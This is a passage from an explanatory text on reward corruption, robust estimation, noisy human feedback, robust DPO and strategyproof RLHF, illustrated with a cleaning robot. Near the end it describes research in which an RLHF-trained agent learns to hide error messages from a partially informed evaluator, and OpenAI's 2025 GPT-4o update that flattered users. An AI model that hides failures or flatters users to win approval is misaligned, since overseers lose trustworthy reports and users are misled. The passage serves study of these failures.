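A false reward may also stand out from those nearby. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, on a scale the designer chooses. It also assumes that the observed rewards of corrupt states break this limit more than those of uncorrupted states do.

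Take five rooms in a row, with a distance of 0.1 between neighbors:

| Room | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Conflicts with other rooms | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm ranks the rooms by their conflicts. It marks room C as corrupt and ignores it. No conflicts remain among the other rooms, so the algorithm stops. Because room C is within 0.1 of rooms B and D, their rewards limit its true reward to between 0.5 and 0.7. To be cautious, the learner uses 0.5.

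If the fault covers several neighboring rooms, the algorithm can reject the wrong readings. Suppose the sensor returns 1.0 in rooms B, C and D, while A and E still read 0.5. Each true reading now conflicts with three others and each false reading with only two, so the algorithm discards the true readings and keeps the false ones. It can also discard a true reward that is much higher than those around it, which is a problem for tasks in which success earns 1 and a near miss earns 0.

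Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two small grids where corrupt tiles had an observed reward of 11 instead of 6. Ordinary training reached a true score of 48. Training with detection reached 64, the best possible score, but needed about twice as many episodes as training on the true rewards. Their proof that the learner finds the best policy requires that policy to avoid every corrupt tile. On the second grid the best policy couldn't avoid them all, but the method still worked because replacing the false rewards with the cautious estimates didn't change which route was best. The researchers designed both grids to fit the distance scale, and they name learning such a scale from data as a priority for future work.

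An agent could also use the limits on a corrupt state's true reward to decide what to ask a supervisor. If the supervisor can reveal the true reward of only a few states, Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking about the states where an answer would most reduce the greatest possible regret, though they haven't tested this.

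## What if some rewards are wildly wrong or deliberately altered?

A sensor that always fails in one room gives the same false reading on every visit, so repeated readings don't help. They can help when false readings are only occasional, but not if the robot simply averages them.

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward is now the weight of the dirt it collects, in grams, according to a scale in its dustbin. After nine cleanings of the kitchen, the scale has returned eight readings of 1 and one of 91. The average is 11, although no reading is close to 11. A reading of 9,001 instead of 91 would have raised the average to 1,001.

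### Estimates that resist a wild reading

The median of means limits the effect of a wildly wrong reading. The robot splits its readings into groups, averages each group, and takes the middle average. With three groups of three, the averages are 1, 1 and 31, so the estimate is 1, and it would still be 1 if the wrong reading had been 9,001.

| Method | What happens to the 91 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
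| Ordinary average | It counts in full | 11 |
| Clipping at 10 | It becomes a 10 | 2 |
| Trimming | The robot drops its highest and lowest readings | 1 |
| Median of means | It affects one group of three | 1 |

The median of means fails when half or more of the groups contain wild readings. If the robot splits 1,000 readings into 37 groups, false readings can move the estimate arbitrarily far only if they are in at least 19 of the groups. Using more groups protects against more false readings, but it makes each group smaller and its average noisier.

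### Guarantees for heavy-tailed rewards

Extreme rewards can also be genuine, for example when the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) studies such rewards in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

A common strategy for bandits adds a margin of error to each option's estimate and picks the option with the highest total. The margin has to be very reliable. After 1,000 rounds, Bubeck and colleagues' version allows only a one-in-a-million chance that an estimate is too low by more than the margin. The table applies their formulas to 1,000 rewards whose squares average at most 1:

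| Estimate | Margin with a 1 in 100 chance of error | Margin with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.55 | 55 |
| Truncated mean | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Median of means | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The ordinary average needs a very wide margin of error because a single extreme reward can distort it badly. The truncated mean counts any reward beyond a limit as zero, and the limit rises as the agent collects more rewards. Catoni's estimator shrinks large deviations roughly logarithmically. In one version, a deviation of 1 counts as about 0.9 and a deviation of 90 as about 8.3.

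As long as the rewards have finite variance, regret with any of the three robust estimates grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for well-behaved rewards. If the variance is infinite, the first two estimates can still keep regret growth logarithmic, but telling similar options apart adds more regret.

Each estimate has practical drawbacks. The truncated mean measures its limit from zero, so adding 100 to every reward can change which option the learner picks. Catoni's estimator requires storing every past reward. According to the survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), Catoni's estimator also requires a known variance, and both it and the median of means must be set up for a particular confidence level. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) extends Catoni's estimator to contextual bandits,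 in which the options and their features can change from round to round.

### When the wild reading was real

The 91 may be correct. Perhaps the tenant's cat knocks over a flowerpot before one cleaning in nine, and the robot collected 91 grams that time. The kitchen then yields 11 grams per cleaning on average, and the robust estimate of 1 is far too low. If the corridor reliably yields 3 grams, a robot that uses the median of means will choose the corridor and collect 8 fewer grams per cleaning on average.

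More readings correct the estimate only if the method can take full account of rare payoffs. With groups of three, about 70% of the groups contain no spill, so the median of the group averages stays at 1 even after a million readings. With three groups of 300, each group contains about 33 spills, and the median is near 11. Clipping rewards at 10 gives an estimate of about 2 however many readings the robot takes. Bubeck and colleagues' guarantees avoid this problem because their methods use larger groups and raise the truncation limit as rewards accumulate.

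Discounting rewards because they are surprising therefore biases the average whenever the extremes are lopsided, since it removes more from one side than the other. Discounting for known noise avoids this bias because the weights don't depend on the reward. If spills of 91 grams were matched by equally common readings of −89, dropping both would leave the average at 1.

Bubeck and colleagues use rare rewards to prove how hard these problems can be. In one case, one option gives a reward of 5 on 4% of tries, the other gives 5 on 2%, and both give nothing otherwise. The average rewards are 0.2 and 0.1, but all the evidence about which option is better comes from the rare rewards, so a learner that trims them will value both options at zero.

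### A budget for altered rewards

The guarantees for heavy tails assume that every reward is a genuine draw from the option's distribution. To cover deliberate changes, researchers assume that an adversary can alter rewards but has a limited budget. If cₜ is the change to the reward in round t, the corruption budget C limits the total size of the changes over all T rounds:

|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_T| ≤ C

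The learner sees the rewards only after any alterations. Changing one reward from 1 to 91 uses 90 points of the budget, the same as raising 90 rewards by 1 point each. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) instead counts the altered rounds, regardless of the size of each change.

A budget suits occasional interference better than a permanent fault. A sensor that reads 1 point too high on every visit to the shower adds 1,000 points of error over 1,000 visits, and the total will eventually exceed any fixed budget if the visits continue.

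*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) cites a proof that an adversary can make a standard algorithm choose almost any action in nearly every round by altering rewards by a total amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The paper's everyday example of altered rewards is click fraud, in which automated clicks make an advertisement look popular.

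The aim is to confine the effect of corruption to a separate term in the regret. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that Lykouris and colleagues' 2018 algorithm had a regret bound multiplied by C, and that Gupta and colleagues replaced the multiplication with an added term in 2019. Both results were for a fixed list of options. Extending the added-term result to options described by features required a different kind of weighting.

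### Confidence-weighted regression

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes each action by a list of d features, x. For the robot, these might be a room's size and whether it has a carpet. The average true reward is θ·x, where θ lists each feature's unknown effect on the reward.

In each round, the algorithm works as follows:

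1. It estimates θ by weighted ridge regression, which means choosing the θ that minimizes h‖θ‖² + Σ wᵢ(θ·xᵢ − r̃ᵢ)². The sum adds up the squared prediction errors of past rounds, each multiplied by its weight wᵢ. The first term, with a strength of h, keeps the estimate from becoming extreme when there is little data.
2. It calculates how uncertain it is about each available action, u(x) = √(xᵀM⁻¹x). The matrix M = hI + Σ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ records how much weighted evidence it has about each combination of features.
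3. It picks the action with the highest θ·x + βu(x), where β sets the size of the margin of error.
4. It gives the new observation a weight of min{1, α/u(x)}, where α is a threshold.

In the simplest case, every room has its own feature, and a room's uncertainty is one divided by the square root of h plus the total weight of its past readings. The table uses an h of 1 and an α of 0.1. The last two columns show how far a 1-point change to the next reading moves the estimate:

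| h plus past weight | Uncertainty | Weight of next reading | Effect without weighting | Effect with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An altered reward does the most harm when the learner has little other evidence, so that is when the algorithm discounts rewards most. This slows learning. In this example, a room needs about 180 readings before new ones get full weight. Without the discount, 99 readings would provide as much evidence.

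The weight limits how much an altered reward can distort the estimate. A change of c to one reward contributes at most |c| × w × u to the estimate's error, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty. Since w is never more than α/u, this is at most α|c|, and all the changes together contribute at most αC. The algorithm adds αC to β so that its margin of error covers the effect of these changes.

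He and colleagues set α in proportion to √d/C, which makes αC about as large as the margin for ordinary noise. With no corruption, α is infinite, every weight is 1, and the method becomes ordinary ridge regression. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most:

d√T + dC

The first term is what the learner would lose without corruption, and the second is the extra loss from the altered rewards. With 5 features, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 50, the terms are 500 and 250. Zhao and colleagues' earlier method had a bound of about C × d√T, which is 25,000 in this example. If the robot can lose at most 1 point per round, it can't lose more than 10,000 points in total, so the earlier bound guarantees nothing.

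### Unfamiliar actions and noisy rewards

In confidence weighting, a reward's weight depends only on the chosen action and the evidence from earlier rounds, so a reading of 91 gets the same weight as a reading of 1. The algorithm includes no step for identifying false rewards.

Inverse-variance weighting asks how noisy an observation is, while confidence weighting asks how little the learner knows about the action:

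| Situation | Inverse-variance weight | Confidence weight |
|---|---|---|
| Precise sensor, rarely cleaned room | High | Low |
| Precise sensor, often cleaned room | High | High |
| Noisy sensor, rarely cleaned room | Low | Low |
| Noisy sensor, often cleaned room | Low | High |

The two rules give different weights to a precise sensor in an unfamiliar room. Its reading is very informative and deserves a high weight unless someone has altered it, in which case the high weight makes the damage worse. Zhao and colleagues used inverse-variance weights and protected the learner by widening the margin of error for every choice in proportion to C, which is why C multiplies their whole bound.

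Kim, Lee and Yun (2026) combine the two kinds of weight in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*. For linear rewards with a known noise variance λ, their rule amounts to giving each observation a weight of 1/λ or α/u, whichever is smaller. For example, an advertisement's click rate based on 10,000 viewings has little random noise, but the clicks may still be fraudulent. The 1/λ limit lets such a precise observation count for more, and the α/u limit stops it from counting too much while the learner knows little about that advertisement.

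Their method also covers yes-or-no rewards, but the bound for corruption then gets worse when some options have success rates very close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues give an example in which altered rewards hide a bad option's few successes. The option then looks even worse, but the algorithm keeps trying it because its uncertainty estimate shrinks too slowly to rule the option out. They leave open whether another algorithm could avoid this problem.

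He and colleagues assume the noise has no heavy tails, so their method doesn't replace the median of means. Kim and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Yu and colleagues that handles corruption together with any noise of finite variance. The method uses adaptive Huber regression, which limits the influence of large prediction errors.

### What no method can avoid

The extra loss of dC is unavoidable, apart from constants and logarithms. Suppose one of ten rooms is worth 0.5 more than the others, and an adversary lowers its reading by 0.5 whenever the robot cleans it, so that all ten rooms look the same. If the robot spreads 1,000 cleanings evenly, it cleans the best room 100 times, and the changes total 50. But it loses 0.5 on each of the other 900 cleanings, for a total of 450. The loss is nine times the total change because the adversary changes nothing while the robot cleans the other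 rooms.

He and colleagues' choice of α also requires knowing the budget C. If the designer guesses C, the guarantee holds only if the true budget is no larger than the guess. A guess of √T, or 100 for 10,000 rounds, keeps the bound at about d√T. If the true budget is larger, the learner may lose a fixed amount per round for as long as it runs.

He et al. prove that any algorithm with the best possible regret on unaltered rewards can fail in this way once C exceeds roughly √T, so a designer can guard against a larger budget only by accepting a worse guarantee when nobody alters the rewards.

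These limits apply to an adversary that sees the learner's action before changing the reward. Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2022), in *Contexts can be Cheap*, consider an adversary that must choose its changes before seeing the action. If the available actions are also drawn at random each round, they achieve regret of about d√T + d^1.5 × C without knowing C. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends this guarantee to cases where the available actions depend on those of the previous round.

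### Sequences of actions and stored data

A robot's actions affect which rooms it can reach next, so altered rewards can distort its learning targets as well. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022) extended confidence weighting to such sequential problems, and to values that aren't a weighted sum of features, in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. They measure uncertainty by how much two value functions could disagree about the new case while still agreeing closely on past data. The loss from corruption remains a separate term, even if the adversary also alters which state comes next.

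*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of past experience and can't try anything new. Each observation's weight now depends on the weights of all the others, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until none changes by more than a factor of two.

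When values are a weighted sum of d features and there are n recorded episodes, corruption adds an error of about dC/n. An earlier method had an error of about d√(C/n). If C/n is 0.01, the new bound is 0.01d and the old one is 0.1d, though the two papers assume different things about when the alterations happen. In experiments with altered data, a practical version improved on the previous best uncertainty-based method by 104%. The theoretical guarantee requires knowing C.

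*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies a harder setting, where rewards can be altered and the true value of each feature can also change every round. The learner again knows C, and its regret is measured on the true rewards.

*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) studies learners that also have a limited supply of resources. One simulation lowered the reward of the best action by 0.20 on 1,200 of 40,000 rounds. The robust method had a relative regret of 0.416%, compared with 0.617% for an unprotected method. When the simulation instead raised the reported use of two resources by 0.10 each, relative regret was 0.907% for the robust method, 0.989% for a method that protected only against altered rewards, and 1.086% for the unprotected method.

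## How much should a learner trust teachers who err or misreport?

A corruption budget protects a learner against the worst that someone could do to its rewards. But most people who give feedback try to help and sometimes make mistakes, and a learner that knows how often they do can make much better use of their feedback.

### One teacher with a known error rate

Suppose the tenant watches the cleaning robot and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) calls the chance that a label is correct the teacher's consistency, C. In the paper's method, Advise, the robot treats the labels as evidence about which action is best instead of converting them into rewards.

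Say the tenant has labeled mopping "right" p times and "wrong" q times. If mopping is the right action, the probability of those labels is C^p × (1 − C)^q. If it is the wrong action, the probability is (1 − C)^p × C^q. When the robot has no other evidence, Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of the two. Most of the factors cancel, leaving only the difference Δ = p − q:

probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

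| Consistency (C) | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

When a teacher's consistency is 0.5, the robot ignores the teacher, whereas the slot-machine players failed to ignore their one-star source. When consistency is below 0.5, the robot does the opposite of what the teacher advises. It treats twelve approvals and ten disapprovals the same as two approvals and no disapprovals.

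The robot also learns from its own rewards, and Griffith and colleagues combine the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. If the robot's experience gives mopping a 30% chance of being the better of two actions, and the tenant's labels give it 94%, the products are 0.3 × 0.94 for mopping and 0.7 × 0.06 for the alternative. Mopping's probability is about 87% after the products are rescaled to add up to 1.

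The formula assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that labeling errors are independent. A tenant who wrongly thinks wooden floors need soaking will approve every time the robot soaks them. After ten approvals, a robot with C set to 0.8 would be more than 99.999% sure that soaking is right.

### Advice or reward?

The older approach converts "right" into a bonus and "wrong" into a penalty, so someone has to choose the size of the bonus. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods of this kind on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. The table shows each method's improvement over learning without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward:

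| Simulated teacher | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, best alternative | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Labels every action, right 55% of the time | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Labels half of actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Labels a tenth of actions, always right | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

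Advise had an advantage here, because it was given the teacher's true consistency, while the alternatives kept settings tuned for a perfect teacher. But a further test showed that no single bonus suits every teacher. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 helped when the teacher was right 80% of the time but badly slowed learning when the teacher was right 55% of the time. Bonuses can also trap a learner in a loop, because it can keep collecting the same praise.

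When the teacher was right 80% of the time and the robot assumed 55% accuracy, the labels had almost no effect. Assuming 100% accuracy made learning faster in both games. But Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating a teacher can lead to a bad policy, especially when labels are rare, since a single mistaken label may then determine what the robot does. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a 2015 study confirmed the value of the approach with human trainers.

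### Several teachers

With several teachers, it is easier to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Each approval adds ln(C / (1 − C)) to the log-odds that an action is right, and each disapproval subtracts it:

| Consistency | Weight of one label |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 |

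One approval from a teacher who is right 90% of the time slightly outweighs five disapprovals from teachers who are right 60% of the time, although a simple majority vote would result in disapproval.

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) tested this situation in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A learner that estimated each trainer's consistency clearly beat one that assumed 0.8 for everyone. In tests with one trainer, results improved as the trainer's consistency moved away from 0.5 in either direction. A trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the learner discovers that the trainer is always wrong. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds on Advise to learn from a crowd.

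### Estimating reliability from agreement

A learner can estimate its teachers' reliability without ever seeing a right answer, by looking at how often they agree. If two teachers make independent errors, good teachers will agree often, because there is one right answer to agree on. For teachers with consistencies C₁ and C₂:

2 × (share of labels on which they agree) − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1)

One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three teachers give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the tenant, her roommate and a neighbor label the same actions:

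| Pair | Agreement | Left side of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant and roommate | 74% | 0.48 |
| Tenant and neighbor | 58% | 0.16 |
| Roommate and neighbor | 56% | 0.12 |

Multiplying the tenant's two numbers and dividing by the third gives (2C − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her consistency is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the roommate and 0.6 for the neighbor. Consistencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement, so the robot also has to assume its teachers are right more often than not.

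When there are more teachers and gaps in the data, the standard approach is a method Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for handling errors in patient records. The learner first takes the majority's verdict as the truth and measures how often each teacher matches it. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving reliable teachers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method can also estimate a teacher's error rate separately for each true answer, which helps when a teacher rarely criticizes good work but often praises bad work.

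These methods fail when teachers share errors. Suppose the tenant is right 90% of the time, while the roommate and the neighbor both repeat a cleaning guide that is right 60% of the time. The roommate and the neighbor always agree with each other, and they agree with the tenant 58% of the time. The formula then gives each of them a consistency of 1.0 and the tenant a consistency of 0.58. The robot would follow the guide and nearly ignore the tenant, its best teacher. Adding a fourth teacher who repeats the same guide would make the error worse.

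### Noisy preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score either one. Training a language model on such choices is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The Bradley-Terry model connects the choices to rewards:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The model predicts that people choose A half the time if the two rewards are equal, 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. It therefore allows for inconsistent choices when two responses are almost equally good. It doesn't allow for annotators pressing the wrong button, which can reverse even an obvious choice.

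Suppose 10% of labels are reversed in this way. A learner that takes the labels at face value will underestimate the gaps:

| True gap in reward | True share choosing A | Recorded share | Gap the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 89% | 2.11 |

Random verifier errors shrink the reward gap between right and wrong answers by the same factor everywhere, so correcting them often does little more than change the step size. But here the large gap shrinks by 54% and the small one by 20%, so the learner will give strong preferences too little weight compared with weak ones. A larger step size can't fix that.

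Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) study two remedies for direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Provably Robust DPO*. DPO trains a language model on preferences without first training a reward model. It treats β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) as the reward for response a to prompt s, where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the policy before training, and β controls how far training can move π from π₀. The DPO loss, L, is low when these implied rewards make the recorded choice likely.

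Label smoothing hedges against a flip rate of ε by mixing in the loss for the opposite choice:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) + ε × L(opposite choice)

Robust DPO subtracts the opposite choice and rescales the result, in the same way as the correction for a verifier's known error rates:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) − ε × L(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the robust loss equals the loss on clean labels. The two remedies treat a single label in opposite ways. With ε at 0.1, one label pushes the policy towards the recorded winner with the following strength:

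| Chance the policy's implied rewards give the recorded winner | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.135 |

Smoothing weakens every label, while robust DPO strengthens every label, including the wrong ones, so that the correct labels can offset the errors. If response A is always better and 10% of labels are reversed, ordinary DPO settles at a 90% preference for A. Smoothing settles at 82% because it adds another 10% noise to labels that are already noisy. Robust DPO keeps moving towards 100%. All three methods rank A higher, so the difference matters mainly when the learner has to weigh one preference against another.

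This accuracy requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that, at a flip rate of ε, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

To test the losses, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and randomly reversed 40% of the 10,000 preferences. The final reviews scored 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing, where the best possible score is about 1. Ordinary DPO with clean labels also scored 0.99. Robust DPO matched it without 25 times the data, which suggests that the task was easy. Smoothing did help when the researchers instead trained a reward model and then optimized the policy against it. The scores were then 0.94 with the robust loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with neither.

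They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, assuming a flip rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. The flip rate is unknown in real data, so they suggest tuning it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking the results on comparisons held back from training.

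### Errors that depend on what people judge

A single flip rate assumes that people are equally likely to misjudge every pair. Suppose they choose the worse response 10% of the time in ordinary pairs, but 60% of the time when the worse response flatters them. If one pair in five contains flattery, the average flip rate is 20%. Correcting with that average changes the learner's picture as follows:

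| Kind of pair | Recorded share for the better response | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 117% |
| One response flatters | 40% | 33% |

The correction exaggerates the preferences that were mostly right and moves the flattery pairs further from the truth.

Much of the research since 2025 has tried to replace the single rate. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) addresses content-dependent noise from several sources, and uses both robust DPO and smoothing as baselines. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that varies between comparisons. *PORT* (2026) works at the level of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. An annotator may reject a response because of one bad sentence, and the usual methods then either apply the same correction to every token or discard the whole pair.

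Some of this noise may not be error. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that people disagree, and that the same annotator may judge differently on another day. It argues that more data is unlikely to remove this uncertainty, so it protects the learner against a range of possible preference probabilities instead of correcting for known flips. Im and Li (2025) analyze how well the results of training carry over to new cases in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), they find that the risk of failure rises with the amount of noise.

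### Teachers who gain by misreporting

People may also give false feedback to get what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a group whose members have different preferences. The true reward is now the group's average, and each member can report false preferences to shift the policy in their favor. A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

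One of their examples works for the robot with two roommates. The first cares only about the kitchen and the second only about the bathroom. The robot can split its time and clean half of each room, or clean three quarters of the kitchen and none of the bathroom:

| Plan | Value to first roommate | Value to second roommate | Total | Total if the first roommate exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
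| Kitchen only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both roommates are honest, the robot splits its time between the kitchen and the bathroom. But the first roommate can pretend to dislike a clean bathroom as much as she likes a clean kitchen. Her reported value for the split then drops from 0.50 to 0, so the robot picks the kitchen plan. She gains 0.25 and the other roommate loses 0.50.

A single person can do far more damage than this. Suppose nine people each value a plan at 1 point. A tenth person prefers another plan by 0.1 points, and that plan includes background music that nobody cares about. If he claims to value the music at 10 points, his plan wins 10 to 9, and the group's true total falls from 9 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one participant can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad in this way. In their construction, as in this example, the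 largest value one person can claim outweighs everyone else's real preferences combined.

### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method (one that makes lying useless) for k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. With ten people, that is at most 10%, however much data the learner has.

The proof treats the learner as a voting system, in which each person's feedback is a ballot and each policy is a candidate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a voting system can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can gain by lying, it must always follow the same voter. Suppose this voter values his favorite policy at 1 and his second choice at just under 1, while everyone else values his second choice at 1 and his favorite at 0. The learner must still pick his favorite, for a total value of 1 instead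 of almost k. The problem remains if the learner chooses at random, because an extended version of the theorem covers that case.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by restricting the problem to cases where the policy can adjust each feature of its behavior independently, so that more kitchen cleaning never means less bathroom cleaning. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature, then takes the median across people, which limits the effect of one exaggerated claim just as it limits the effect of one extreme measurement. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method picks the policy whose worst plausible result is best.

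The uncertainty leaves some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain, as long as the comparisons cover the full range of possible behavior.

The median has the same weakness here as in the flowerpot example. Say 60 people would each lose 1 point from a feature and 40 would each gain 3. The average is a gain of 0.6, but the median is a loss of 1, so the learner rejects a feature that would benefit the group overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee includes an error for replacing the average with the median, and this error shrinks as more people take part. It does shrink if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but with lopsided opinions like these, the gap stays the same however many people take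 part.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An honest, careful evaluator can still reward the wrong behavior if she can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only some of the evidence, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes she sees everything, so even with unlimited data it trains the policy to look good to her.

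In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2, and not trying 0. When the log is silent, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried:

| What the agent does | True average | How it looks if she suspects a hidden failure 10% of the time | How it looks if she suspects one 70% of the time |
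|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Training teaches the agent to hide errors when the evaluator is trusting. With these numbers, honesty earns more reward than hiding errors once the evaluator suspects a hidden failure more than half the time. Lang and colleagues found the same kind of switch in a small simulation, exactly where their theory predicted it.

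An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation produces no message, so she suspects that the agent skipped it, and the agent learns to fill the log with details she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation.

They prove that whenever this kind of training produces a policy worse than the best one, at least one of the two occurs. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the evaluator's overestimates, minus her underestimates. If the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, it must have increased her overestimates or reduced her underestimates. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence.

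Adding evaluators wouldn't help, because they would all read the same log. They would also agree with each other, so a method that estimates reliability from agreement would rate them highly.

A learner can do better if it knows what the evaluator sees and what she believes about the rest. When Lang and colleagues built this knowledge into the training, the agent found the best policy in three of four simulated cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Standard training found it in none. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so her feedback reveals only the average value of the two possibilities. Many different rewards fit that average, and some of them favor hiding errors. In such cases, the evaluator needs to see more, which she could do by occasionally making a full inspection or by questioning the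 agent.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

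OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal, based on user ratings, probably increased the flattery because such ratings can favor agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small change in the weights can have a large effect on behavior. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9:

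| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Training favors the same answer as the weight rises from 10% to 40%, but somewhere between 40% and 60% it starts to favor the flattering one. Because the ratings are biased in one direction, collecting them from millions more people wouldn't change the weight at which this happens.

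OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. A small group of users tried the new model before launch and seemed to like it, based on measures such as their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and launched the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a launch even when the metrics are good.

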